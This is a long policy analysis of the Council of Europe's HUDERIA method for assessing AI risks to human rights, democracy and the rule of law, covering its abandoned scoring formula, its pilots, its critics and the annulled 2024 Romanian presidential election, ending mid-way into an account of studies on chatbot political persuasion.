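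The count can also make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose a company tests a powerful model internally and only 300 employees use it. An assessor who counted only those employees and judged extinction unlikely would score it at 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5, which is moderate. That would be a careless reading, because the question includes people the system affects indirectly. But the question also asks the team to imagine that the project "optimally scales", meaning it grows as the developer hopes. This encourages the team to think about future customers, but a theft or an accident might cause the catastrophe before there are any.

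Leslie and colleagues included an additional safeguard for very large projects. If a system could affect more than 100,000 people over more than ten years, the project team should set up an oversight board representing those people and do a full human rights impact assessment. But the rule applied only if the team had rated at least one harm as "possible" or higher, so a risk of extinction rated "unlikely" would not have triggered it on its own.

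Most large systems would probably have triggered the rule anyway, because some lesser harm, such as discrimination, is nearly always possible. A potentially more serious problem is a drafting error: the rule refers to questions 64 to 83, but these numbers do not match the questionnaire. Question 64 is about working conditions and has no likelihood scale. The questions about harm to democracy begin at number 95, so software that applied the rule literally would not have counted a threat to elections. The numbers presumably come from an earlier version.

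### The authors' defence

Leslie and colleagues knew that scores like this are crude. They cited published criticism of risk matrices, the grids that organisations use to combine severity and probability, and said they had tested and adjusted the distribution of their scores with such problems in mind.

Their main justification was precaution. Teams had to rate the gravity of the worst case, not the typical one, so that protection would come first where there was uncertainty and reasonable grounds for concern. They also gave severity more weight than likelihood. Gravity and the number of people affected could together contribute 6 points and likelihood only 4, in line with UN guidance that severity is the predominant factor in human rights risk. A threat to life could therefore never fall in the low band. Even if it was unlikely and the system affected very few people, it would score 5.5.

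One of the two examples they used to illustrate this caution is wrong. They wrote that a likely serious harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people would count as high risk. By their own tables, it scores 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate, and their matrix of possible totals also gives 5.5. They may have meant a critical harm or a very likely one, since either would score 6.5. Their other example, a possible catastrophic harm from the same system, is correct, with a score of 6.5. The error doesn't affect the formula, but it makes the formula appear to rate medium-sized harms higher than it did.

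The choice of addition needs some explanation. Risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Leslie and colleagues added points instead because they regarded their categories as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each step up stands for a multiplication of the underlying quantity. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers:

log(loss × probability) = log(loss) + log(probability)

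This argument is reasonable for the number of people, where the steps are tenfold, but much weaker for likelihood. The proposal defined "likely" as probable, which normally means more than 50%, so "very likely" cannot be even twice as high. "Unlikely" covers everything from "low" to "highly improbable", so chances of one in ten and one in a billion could both receive a single point. The scale is therefore least informative about small probabilities, which matter most for catastrophic hazards.

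The proposed score can rank a likely accident that kills one person above a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people. If the system that could cause the accident affects fewer than 10,000 people, the accident scores 7.5 and extinction scores 7. Yet the expected deaths are less than one from the accident and 8,000 from the extinction risk.

The authors would have objected to this comparison, because they did not think human rights could be reduced to a quantified cost-benefit analysis. They also described their numbers as ordinal, giving an order and not real amounts. These are good reasons not to rank every harm by expected deaths, but they do not explain why the single death should come first, since even an ordinal scale is supposed to get the order right.

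The best defence of the score is that it was provisional. The team would use it only to decide how much effort to put into the next stages, where they would reassess each harm with the people it might affect. They would then estimate gravity in context instead of assuming the worst, and correct the number of people for each harm separately. That would have at least partly fixed the problem with the chatbot and the single death.

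The team would also consider, for the first time, how far victims could recover. Leslie and colleagues defined four levels of "remediability", from harms that people overcome without any problem to irreversible ones such as death. They put loss of social trust and declining confidence in the legal order at the second-worst level, for harms that a society can overcome only with serious difficulty and lasting effects.

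Probability became much less important at this later stage. The proposal followed UN guidance that organisations should set priorities by severity and consider probability afterwards or not at all, so a low probability would not have moved extinction down the list. The formula alone is a poor guide to catastrophic hazards, but the whole procedure would probably have treated them better.

### From a formula to the user's choice

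The Council of Europe's permanent staff dropped the score almost as soon as they took over the work. In the *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (17 May 2022), the secretariat of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote that the method could rely "to a large extent" on the Turing proposal and on work by the earlier committee. It renamed the first stage COBRA and planned to turn it into a threshold test. Users would answer specific questions based on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and on research about democracy and the rule of law. If the answers did not indicate significant risk, the system would need no further assessment.

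The outline contained no formula, but it promised "clear, concrete and objective criteria" and a uniform approach. It proposed putting the method in an appendix to the treaty and having the treaty require national authorities to supervise its use.

A confidential Council of Europe draft, which the civil liberties organisation Statewatch has put online, shows the next step. It is undated, but it must be later than the outline because it contains material that the secretariat was still planning in May 2022. The secretariat now named scale, scope and likelihood as the variables that "would need to be part of the calculus" in the first stage. Scope now also covered how long the effects last. The secretariat still left reversibility to the later assessment.

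The draft left the choice of formula, "whether qualitative or quantitative or a combination of these", to the states that would join the treaty. Each government would still have had to choose a method, and companies in that country could have expected to use it. The secretariat intended to keep the method in an annex to the treaty.

The Council of Europe had dropped both ideas by November 2024, when it adopted HUDERIA as separate guidance. It left the choice of method to "the authorities or, where applicable, the AI project teams" and described the variables as ones that "may be employed". Reversibility now counted from the first stage. The April 2026 edition did not change this.

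| Version | Variables in the first stage | Who decides how to combine them | Intended status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing proposal, September 2021 | Gravity, people affected, likelihood | The authors, through a fixed formula | Tool for complying with a binding treaty |
| Outline, May 2022 | None named; a series of questions instead | Not addressed | Appendix to the treaty |
| Leaked draft, undated | Scale, scope, likelihood | Each state | Annex to the treaty |
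| HUDERIA, November 2024 | Scale, scope, reversibility, probability | Authorities or project teams | Non-binding guidance |

Neither the outline nor the leaked draft gives a reason for dropping the score. Both assume that national authorities are better placed to make such choices, and both stress compatibility with what industry already does. A single formula would have been hard to reconcile with either. States would probably also have been reluctant to write half-points and thresholds into a treaty, although no published document confirms this.

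### What HUDERIA lost and gained

The change matters most for harms that look unlikely. Under the Turing proposal, a team that considered extinction unlikely would have had to confirm this with others and take full precautions in the meantime. Under HUDERIA, a team may decide after COBRA that it needs no further assessment because the impacts are "insignificant or unlikely". Read literally, the "or" allows a team to stop because of low probability alone, however severe the harm would be, and nobody outside the team has to check the estimate.

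HUDERIA also drops the instruction to assume the worst case. Leslie and colleagues defined gravity as the seriousness of a harm's expected consequence in a "worst-case scenario". HUDERIA defines scale as the seriousness of the expected consequence. A team can still consider the worst case, but a developer who prefers to assess a typical outcome can do so without violating the guidance.

HUDERIA also gives probability more weight later in the process, when users prioritise mitigation by both probability and severity, whereas the Turing proposal put severity first. Using both is sensible for most systems, since a company should usually fix a frequent problem before a rare one that is similarly serious. But for a catastrophic hazard, it gives a sceptical team a second opportunity to set the problem aside.

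Dropping the score also left HUDERIA without a common standard. If two companies had scored similar models at 6 and 8, a regulator or journalist could have compared their answers and asked about the difference. Outsiders will not easily be able to compare results from companies that invent their own methods. The loss is limited, though, because teams chose the gravity and likelihood levels themselves in the Turing proposal and could turn an 8 into a 7 by changing one answer.

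On the other hand, HUDERIA avoids the formula's errors. It has no ceiling at one million people, and its users can treat eight billion deaths as graver than one and distinguish a one-in-ten chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. Considering reversibility from the beginning should help them identify harms from which nobody could recover. Considering duration, and giving weight to lasting effects on institutions as HUDERIA suggests, should also help them identify a permanent loss of democracy.

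A careful developer could therefore improve on the Turing formula by adding gravity levels above a single death, dividing "unlikely" into several steps, and counting the potential victims of each harm instead of the system's users. HUDERIA explicitly permits such methods, but it would also permit a matrix that treats every unlikely harm as low risk, which would take less work.

The Council of Europe could have removed the formula and kept rules that did not depend on it, such as the requirement to obtain an outside opinion before dismissing a potentially catastrophic harm as unlikely and the instruction to describe the worst case. Dropping these rules seems to have been a greater loss than dropping the score.

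### Vague words for severity

Even without a formula, a team has to decide how serious a harm is. In *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, the legal scholars Malgieri and Santos (2025) argued that many assessment methods define severity with words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", which are little more than synonyms for it. They concluded that most of the EU's digital rules requiring such assessments are meaningless without usable criteria. They reviewed HUDERIA among other frameworks but did not single it out.

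The criticism fits HUDERIA's definition of scale as seriousness, which does not help a team that is unsure how serious something is. The other variables are more concrete because a team can count people, estimate how long an effect will last and ask whether victims could recover. The Turing proposal was slightly better on scale. Its definition of catastrophic harm was also partly circular, since it included "catastrophic prejudices or impairments", but the proposal gave examples and distinguished critical from serious harm by whether the damage lasts.

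Malgieri and Santos suggested looking at three kinds of evidence. A team would first ask which legal rules an AI system might infringe, how many at once, for how long, for how many people and whether the infringement is reversible. It would then find out how serious the infringement seems to the individuals concerned, their group and society. Finally, it would consider the practical consequences for people's lives, including money and well-being. The team would rate each criterion low, medium or high.

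They did not want to add up the results because, in their view, severity is not "a straightforward mathematical calculation". The factors depend on each other, and someone has to judge the case as a whole. This reasoning supports the Council of Europe's decision not to impose a formula, but it does not justify offering so little in its place.

Malgieri and Santos's approach could also help with a difficulty in the Turing proposal. Leslie and colleagues put loss of life at the top of their gravity table while acknowledging that human rights have no predetermined order of importance. Malgieri and Santos pointed out that courts sometimes rank these rights. The European Court of Human Rights has described the right to life and the prohibition of torture as among the most fundamental provisions of the European Convention on Human Rights. An assessor who gives special weight to a threat to life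 can therefore cite the court instead of relying on the table.

The proposal has a significant gap for catastrophic hazards because Malgieri and Santos deliberately left out likelihood, which they considered easier to quantify once a team has established severity. That is plausible for a welfare system, where an authority can test the error rate on a sample of old files, but much less so for a disaster that has never happened. Almost everyone would agree that killing millions of people is as severe as a harm can be, so the disagreement would be about whether a particular model makes it more likely.

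## How HUDERIA has been tried out since 2025

Since June 2025 the Council of Europe has trained officials in HUDERIA, discussed it with companies and supported a pilot among Ukrainian startups. Most of these trials were training exercises, and the organisers have published few details, so the trials have so far revealed little about how teams judge severity without a formula or whether two teams would reach similar conclusions about the same system.

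### Training for officials

About 90 people attended the first HUDERIA Academy, a three-day course in Strasbourg in June 2025. They included staff of justice ministries, ombudsman institutions, data protection authorities, security services and national parliaments, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) on the final session of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Initial feedback was positive. Several delegations were discovering the method more than six months after the committee had adopted it. The meeting report does not identify any AI systems that participants assessed or any resulting changes to HUDERIA.

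A smaller workshop on cybercrime followed in Bucharest in September 2025. Morgan Briggs of the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that participants had worked through a case-study scenario and looked for risk factors in data collection, the model's behaviour and interactions between stakeholders. Her main conclusion was that people learn the method better by practising it. This is useful for planning courses, but it does not establish that the participants found the right risks.

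Two more specialised courses took place in Paris in autumn 2026. In September, the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, held an Academy on health, attended by 30 policymakers, health professionals and others. The November course was for local government. The Congress of Local and Regional Authorities, the Council of Europe's assembly of local politicians, reported that teams from 20 authorities had learned to assess risks and had asked for continued support.

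The local course had the most promising design. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities* page, the organisers planned to test HUDERIA on one "high-priority local level use case" and draw lessons for adapting it. If all 20 teams assessed the same system, comparing their answers would show how far HUDERIA's results depend on who applies it. That would be the best evidence yet on the drawbacks of dropping a common score, and the Council could publish it without embarrassing any city.

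### Discussions with companies

The Academy is for the public sector, and a separate forum, the HUDERIA Platform, is for the private sector. The Platform first met in June 2025, right after the Academy. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025) announced a meeting of 20 to 25 technical experts, who would give feedback on whether HUDERIA was practical for people who build and deploy AI.

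In her speech *AI and Human Rights* that October, Hanne Juncher, the Council's director of security, integrity and rule of law, said the companies wanted regular workshops, tools and practical guides (Juncher, 2025). She invited businesses to "bring your toughest use cases". That invitation was open to developers of frontier models, but she did not name the companies involved or any system they had discussed.

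The second Platform meeting, in February 2026, dealt with more practical matters. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026), participants discussed how usable the COBRA Resources were, how they fitted with other frameworks, who should do what, what to document and how to handle grievances. They also talked about an online tool and a private-sector needs assessment, presumably to find out what help companies need before they can use HUDERIA.

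The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for a company to admit that it finds a question confusing or irrelevant. It also allowed the Council to publish the criticisms without names, but the announcement lists only topics.

The online tool was still at an early stage in 2026. The secretariat proposed a feasibility study in November 2025, and in April 2026 invited experts presented a "potential" tool that would make the resources more interactive and work alongside existing ones. The idea goes back to the digital platform in the Turing proposal.

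Building the tool could reopen the argument over scoring. If the software is to advise users on whether they need a full assessment, its designers must decide how it combines severity with probability. Many users would probably accept the default, so a default that treated unlikely harms as minor could do more damage than the same option in a guidance document. The designers could instead leave the judgement to the user, but the tool would then be little more than a convenient questionnaire.

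### The Ukrainian sandbox

The pilot closest to ordinary use is in Ukraine, where startups test products in a government "sandbox" with help from regulators. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* page describes the project as the "first large-scale national application of HUDERIA". The Council and its Ukrainian partners planned to produce simplified assessment tools, document templates and a prototype for AI-assisted evaluation.

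Olha Osinska, who runs the sandbox at Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, presented the pilot to the Committee on Artificial Intelligence in November 2025. When the Italian delegation asked what public authorities gained from it, the Ukrainians answered that regulators learn which problems companies run into and can use this when making policy. In reply to Israel, they said that specialists from ministries such as health and education take part directly. The Ukrainian pilot therefore included officials from outside the company who could question its answers, which HUDERIA lacks elsewhere.

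The participating companies worked in government technology, medicine, the digital economy, culture and defence, according to *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox* by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. The ministry reported that the companies had improved their product architecture, business processes and strategies, and had found technical and legal weaknesses before these caused financial or reputational damage. However, it was describing the whole sandbox, which provides several kinds of expert advice. It is impossible to tell how many of the improvements came from HUDERIA, or whether any of them concerned democracy or the rule of law.

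Outsiders cannot check either, because the ministry promised when it launched the programme that all test data, including the risks identified, would remain confidential and available only to the company concerned (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Free audit and consultations for innovative startups*). The promise makes sense, since small companies might not otherwise volunteer their products for examination, but it also means that the largest trial of HUDERIA may leave no public assessments.

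### No published assessment

Searches of the Council of Europe's website, the wider web and news coverage, up to early December 2026, found no completed HUDERIA assessment of a real AI system. The searches did not cover academic preprints, where a university team may have published one, and companies or authorities may have completed assessments privately. In April 2026, several organisations applying for observer status with the Council's new technology committee mentioned HUDERIA as a model that they "use, implement, or draw inspiration from", according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). That could mean anything from carrying out a full assessment to borrowing a checklist.

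The same searches found no trial of HUDERIA on a general-purpose or frontier model. Some of the Ukrainian startups may well have built products on top of one, but assessing a medical chatbot is different from assessing the model behind it. A startup can describe its patients and the advice they will receive, but it can do little to find out what else people could make the underlying model do. Nothing in the record so far shows how well HUDERIA works for assessing the underlying model, so any judgment of how it handles systemic and catastrophic hazards has to rest on its text.

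### What is finished and what is missing

The COBRA Resources are the first part of a larger set of supporting documents, which the Council calls the HUDERIA Model. A new committee took over work on the rest in 2026. In October it adopted the guidance on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities, which had been due by the end of the year. The table shows where the work stood in December 2026.

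| Part of the HUDERIA Model | Status |
|---|---|
| COBRA Resources A, B, C, E and F | Adopted November 2025 |
| COBRA Resource D | Left out |
| Stakeholder engagement process | Adopted October 2026 |
| Roles and responsibilities over an AI project's life | Adopted October 2026 |
| Procurement guidelines | In preparation; a working group met in June 2026 |
| Report on compatibility with other frameworks | In preparation; a working group met in June 2026 |
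| Templates and workflow for documentation | Postponed until the other parts are further along |

The stakeholder guidance could matter for systemic hazards. When delegates discussed a draft in April 2026, they asked for more attention to people whom a system affects indirectly. One example is a voter who never uses a chatbot but lives with the result of an election it influenced. Some delegates also wanted more focus on what distinguishes AI from other technologies, although they recognised that AI is increasingly interconnected with those technologies.

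The Committee on Artificial Intelligence examined only Resources A, B, C, E and F in draft in November 2025, so Resource D was presumably removed or set aside earlier. Neither the meeting report nor the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2025) mentions D, and the searches found no document that gives its content or the reason for leaving it out. The missing letter is not evidence that the drafters rejected a list about large-scale risks, since D could equally have duplicated another list.

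### The new committee and its plans for advanced AI

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence's mandate ended in December 2025. On 18 November 2025, the Council's member governments had decided to set up its successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET). CDNET elected the old committee's chair, the Spanish law professor Mario Hernández Ramos, to lead it, and admitted 24 of the civil society groups that had observed its predecessor. Delegates have yet to settle whether CDNET should work only on AI or on other new technologies too.

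CDNET has announced no work specifically on frontier models. At its first meeting, in April 2026, delegates discussed which subjects deserved attention and showed particular interest in areas including quantum technologies, neurotechnology, online hate speech, AI companions, robotics and "autonomous tools". Only the last is close to the dangers of the most capable models. The list does not include biological weapons, loss of control over AI or the use of AI to seize power.

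Two planned reports could still take up these subjects. The first is a study of trends in the use of AI that raise issues for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for which a working group met in May and June 2026. The second will follow it and set out a "strategic vision" for the Council on the challenges ahead. Because the first report's title refers to the *use* of AI, it may focus on particular applications, as Article 16 of the Framework Convention does. The second has a broader subject and seems the more natural place to discuss frontier models. CDNET will next meet in full on 6–8 April 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* page.

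In 2025 the Council's Directorate of Internal Oversight began evaluating whether the organisation's AI work was relevant, effective and worth adding to what others do. The secretariat expected the results to guide the Council's future work on AI.

### The 2021 warning about performances

Two nonprofits, the research institute Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on civil liberties, foresaw some of these problems before HUDERIA existed. Impact assessments were popular at the time. In a Council of Europe consultation, 81% of respondents had chosen them as a way of governing AI, while 70% had chosen audits. The two groups' joint *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* supported impact assessments but warned that the method could become "performative, weakened, or ineffective". ECNL's *Recommendations for incorporating human rights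 into AI impact assessments* (2021) more bluntly called the danger "human rights washing".

Data & Society and ECNL start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. An organisation is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. An assessment produces only the explanation. If no outside body can act on it, a company may carry out the assessment when convenient, describe the risks it is comfortable with and use the document to defend a decision it has already made. The two organisations therefore wanted legislation to require assessments and provide for enforcement. They also wanted affected communities to help decide what counts as a harm and whether to deploy a system at all.

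HUDERIA addresses part of this criticism. The two groups complained that human rights assessments rarely look at a system both before and after its release, and HUDERIA calls for reassessment throughout a system's life. Its stakeholder element at least gives affected people a way to take part. But the Council went against the criticism on accountability by leaving the whole exercise, including any publication of the results, to whoever uses the methodology. When the states agreed in November 2025 to continue the work, they explicitly recalled HUDERIA's "non-binding and inspirational character".

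The trials do not show that anyone has used HUDERIA in bad faith. A training course is not a performance in the sense that Data & Society and ECNL meant, because a company cannot use a classroom exercise to defend a product. The Ukrainian pilot met part of their request, since ministry specialists worked with the companies. But the sandbox was voluntary, and its confidentiality rule kept the findings from journalists, customers and the people affected. The planned AI-assisted evaluation would help a small company with no lawyer, but it could also make it easy to produce a full set of plausible answers that nobody had thought about.

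A legal duty would not solve all of these problems. Organisations can fill in compulsory forms as thoughtlessly as voluntary ones, and companies may be more candid when they know their answers will stay private. Data & Society and ECNL acknowledged that people can abuse any governance process. Their stronger argument is about who can challenge the answers. In the Dutch benefits affair, the tax authority did not correct itself, and it was the Data Protection Authority and the parliamentary inquiry that established what had happened. They could do so because they had files to examine and families to hear from.

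Self-assessment is weakest for catastrophic hazards from frontier models, where an error would do the most harm. Outsiders would have less evidence to check it against. The developer would be estimating the probability of something that has never happened, using tests it may not have published, and would have a strong commercial interest in a low estimate. There would be no victims yet whose complaints could contradict that estimate.

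CDNET's procurement guidelines might offer a modest remedy. A ministry buying an AI system could demand a HUDERIA assessment, have its own experts examine it and refuse the contract if the answers were poor. This would make the ministry a forum in Bovens's sense without a new treaty. It would work best for products that a government buys for one purpose, such as software for detecting benefit fraud. It would constrain frontier developers less, because their models may do the most harm through a customer with no public contract, or before they are sold to anyone.

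## An annulled election and persuasive chatbots: what the democracy dimension can register

HUDERIA's drafters could borrow methods for assessing human rights from existing practice, but they had almost nothing to borrow for democracy. When they surveyed other AI impact assessments in 2021, they found only one question about democracy, a very general one in a checklist by an EU expert group. They had to decide for themselves what an assessor should look for, and their choices still affect which harms HUDERIA can register.

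### Rights as proxies

A working group of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote the first draft of the Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021) in March 2021. The paper points out that democracy is cultural, institutional and social as well as legal, so a country can have good election laws without being a democracy. But it considers such ideas "too vague to be of use, in practice" for judging a particular AI system.

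The group therefore proposed using individual rights, such as freedom of speech, freedom of association and freedom from discrimination, as proxies for democracy and the rule of law, which are hard to measure directly. An assessor would treat a system's interference with these rights as a sign of harm to democracy. The group also gave a practical reason for this approach, which was to avoid developing a completely new chapter alongside the one on rights.

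At its March meeting, the committee's policy development group concluded that the use of proxies "deserves to be further analysed", according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021). In May the group discussed why proxies were needed and welcomed them. The doubts that the Council of Europe recorded at that meeting were about a separate proposal to include benchmarks based on how countries are classified for their respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

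By then the working group had revised its draft. The Council of Europe's May version listed six rights as proxies for democracy: private life, freedom of thought, freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and association, non-discrimination, and free elections. To use them in that version, an assessor would identify the system and its possible applications, choose the relevant rights, split them into components, consider how the system might affect each component, and then select indicators.

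Facial recognition at a political rally, for example, can interfere with freedom of assembly, which includes the freedom to gather spontaneously. People who expect cameras to identify them may stay at home. The assessor records an interference with their right and infers from it that public debate will suffer, because fewer people will turn up to support a cause.

One advantage of this approach is that courts have spent decades defining these rights, so two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a system restricts free speech than on whether it weakens democratic culture. Rights violations can also give early warning, since a government that wants to avoid an election may well start by silencing journalists.

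Its weakness is that a violation may indicate a threat to democracy without indicating how large the threat is. The drafters recognized this, writing that democracy is "not reducible" to a set of rights and that small violations of individual rights could correspond to major threats to democratic institutions. An assessor who rated only the violations would then rate the threat too low, and might not notice it if no right had been violated.

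### Individual, collective and societal harm

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, was the policy development group's consultant in 2021. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), which she published that September, helps explain what proxies can miss. It divides the harm that AI can do into three types according to whose interests suffer.

*Individual harm* affects an identifiable person, such as someone a biased facial recognition system misidentifies. *Collective harm* is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, in this case all the people of colour the system treats unfairly. *Societal harm* affects an interest that everybody shares, such as living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Even people who never encounter the system have this interest, and adding up the individual cases does not capture the damage to it.

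Smuha also gives the example of election manipulation. A company may use personal data to influence people with targeted political messages. This harms those people's privacy or autonomy, but if the messages affect the result, the consequences extend to voters who never saw them.

Smuha gave three reasons why legal remedies for individuals often fail to stop such practices. People may not know that a system has harmed them (the knowledge gap problem). They may know, but think the harm is too small to be worth a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Or they may have agreed to the practice in return for a service they like, without considering how it affects others (the egocentrism problem). She also observed that societal harm tends to appear late, builds up through repetition and usually has many contributors.

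This makes rights less useful as proxies. Smuha warned that rights and societal harms may not correspond one to one, though she did not think human rights were obsolete and argued that most of them also protect a social good. Among other remedies, she proposed mandatory, published impact assessments that would cover democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights.

### What HUDERIA took from each approach

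The adopted text contains both ways of thinking, and they do not fit together very well.

Area 16, the heading for democracy, still relies mainly on rights. The Council of Europe's description begins with individuals' ability to take part in public affairs, vote, stand for office and access government services. It says that protecting human rights ensures political pluralism "in large part", and all the legal provisions it lists come from human rights instruments. It goes somewhat beyond rights by mentioning independent media, a range of political parties, and accurate and trustworthy information. Its examples of risk include deception, manipulation and intimidation at local, national or global level.

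The adopted calibration rule, HUDERIA's suggestion for combining severity and probability, is closer to Smuha's concept of societal harm. For human rights, a team considers effects on each affected person, but for democracy and the rule of law it may consider "high scope and long-lasting effects on persons, institutions and society in general". The team can therefore give weight to damage to an institution even if each citizen's loss is tiny. This rule is the clearest basis in HUDERIA for registering a systemic hazard.

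However, the steps before and after calibration focus on people. When mapping impacts, the team determines whether the system will operate close to decisions or actions that may affect persons. It then rates the four variables for each area of concern "and each affected group". The definition of reversibility covers only affected persons and does not mention restoring an institution, such as an electoral commission that the public no longer trusts.

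An assessor may not reach area 16. List F, the shortcut by sector, includes democracy under all six headings for democratic processes, among them elections, public discourse and the media, but under none of the sixteen headings for essential private services. A company that makes a chatbot would probably start with "information technology and networks" or "communication services", where the suggestions cover privacy, expression and children but not democracy. The list is only illustrative, and a careful team would also read the media entry, which mentions disinformation. The omission is still strange, given how many people get political information from private technology companies.

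### Romania, November and December 2024

Romania is a test case because a court there concluded that digital technology had damaged an election. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Elena Lasconi came second, beating the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, by 2,740 votes to qualify for the run-off.

The Constitutional Court validated the first round on 2 December. Two days later the president, Klaus Iohannis, declassified notes from the interior ministry's internal protection directorate, the domestic and foreign intelligence services and the special telecommunications service (Dobrescu, 2025, *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*). The notes alleged manipulation of TikTok, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 6 December,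 two days before the run-off, the Court annulled the whole election on its own initiative. The decision was unanimous and final.

According to OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis by a Polish research centre, the Court found that Georgescu's campaign had violated the equality of candidates by using AI and "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies". The Court also objected to campaign funding from undeclared sources. Radio Moldova reported that the Court had concluded these problems distorted citizens' votes and compromised the free expression of the voters' will.

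The Court did not explain in any detail which AI systems the campaign had used, or how. Much of its reasoning would apply to a campaign without AI, since candidates can use ordinary technology to hide their funding or publish an advertisement without the required label. In *The Romanian 2024 Election Annulment*, IFES, an organisation that supports elections worldwide, placed digital technologies alongside illicit political finance, hybrid warfare and threats to the integrity of information.

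The evidence was also disputed. The intelligence notes described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active about two weeks before the vote, and payments of about $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu, although he had declared no campaign spending. They alleged Russian involvement but contained little that the public could check. Later that month the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that benefited Georgescu. It remained unclear whether the party had intended this.

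Even if every allegation was correct, nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed. Many Romanians were angry with the established parties and might have chosen Georgescu anyway. Still, the race for second place was so close that almost any influence could have decided it.

In January 2025, the Venice Commission published an urgent report on the cancellation of elections by constitutional courts. The report set out general standards and did not rule on whether the Romanian court had been right. In the Commission's view, a court should cancel an election only in exceptional circumstances, as a last resort, when violations may have affected the outcome. The decision should identify the violations and the evidence, and should not rest solely on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot verify. The Commission acknowledged that violations through online campaigning are particularly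 difficult to prove.

The Romanian court's brief reasoning is hard to reconcile with these standards. They also suggest why an assessment before an election could be valuable. A platform can spend months finding out how easily someone could manipulate its recommendations, while a court has only days to decide whether to discard millions of votes.

### Who was affected, and who could have foreseen it?

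Smuha's categories give three different answers to the question of who was affected in Romania, assuming that the main allegations were true.

| Type of harm | Who suffered it | The harm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Rival candidates, such as Ciolacu | May have lost a place in the run-off because of an unlawful campaign |
| Collective | TikTok users who saw the videos | Received paid political messages without knowing that someone had paid for them |
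| Societal | Everyone in Romania, including people who do not use TikTok | Could no longer rely on the vote to settle who would govern |

Watching an unlabelled video about a politician did each user only slight harm, and few people would sue over it even if they found out. An assessor who considered only the users would probably rate the harm as widespread but minor. The harm to society was much graver, and the calibration rule would allow the assessor to rate it accordingly.

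The most obvious proxy is the European Convention's right to free elections, which HUDERIA lists under area 16, but it concerns the choice of a legislature. In early 2025 the European Court of Human Rights declared Georgescu's complaint inadmissible because the Romanian presidency does not fall within that right. An assessor could still have relied on the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which HUDERIA also lists and which has a broader right to vote. But the case shows that the limits of a legal right can have little to do with the importance of an election.

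Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on the system being assessed. The developer of a video-editing or captioning tool could have predicted that some customers would make political propaganda, but could hardly have predicted that they would contribute to the annulment of a presidential election in Romania.

TikTok was in a much better position. It had about nine million users in Romania and controlled the recommender system, the software that selects the videos people see. TikTok's assessors would have found several relevant prompts in HUDERIA. List A's example of a global system is a recommender that an international social media platform uses to personalise news. List B covers people who might exploit a system for political purposes, and list C mentions the spread of disinformation at scale.

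It therefore seems that HUDERIA could have registered this hazard, at least in general terms, but TikTok would have learned little from the assessment. EU law already required TikTok to assess risks to elections, and the European Commission opened an investigation in December 2024 into whether it had done so properly. The hard part was noticing during the campaign that coordinated accounts were succeeding in one country. HUDERIA's iterative review could have helped if TikTok had chosen to reassess whenever political activity rose suddenly before an election.

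### Did the rerun repair the harm?

Romania held a new election in May 2025. The electoral authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, and the Constitutional Court had upheld the decision. George Simion, a nationalist who had Georgescu's support, won the first round with about 41%, but Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the run-off with 53.6%.

The harm to the affected persons was largely reversible, because voters got another chance to choose a president and the candidates could campaign again. The institutions also worked, in that the country had an elected president within six months.

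The rerun did not restore everything. More than nine million valid votes no longer counted, including 2.1 million for Georgescu, whose supporters could not vote for him again. Lasconi had qualified for a run-off that was never held, and she received less than 3% in the rerun. People who believed that Georgescu had been cheated had a new reason to distrust the courts, and belief in Russian interference gave others a reason to doubt future results as well.

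The annulment caused part of this damage, so an assessor should not attribute all of it to the technology. But an assessor could reasonably have predicted that any remedy would also do harm. A court that orders a new vote cannot make people trust the result. HUDERIA's definition of reversibility would cover the lost votes more easily than the lost trust, although an assessor could record the lost trust as a long-lasting effect on an institution.

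A rerun is also possible only if somebody discovers the manipulation in time. If the intelligence notes had appeared a year later, Romania would have had a president in office and no easy way to repeat the election. The same would be true if a subtler influence had left no suspicious accounts or payments.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

A general-purpose chatbot could influence voters in that way, because it talks to each of them in private. In December 2025 *Science* and *Nature* published large experiments on whether such conversations change people's political views.

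In the larger study, published in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared these participants with a control group and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models had made.

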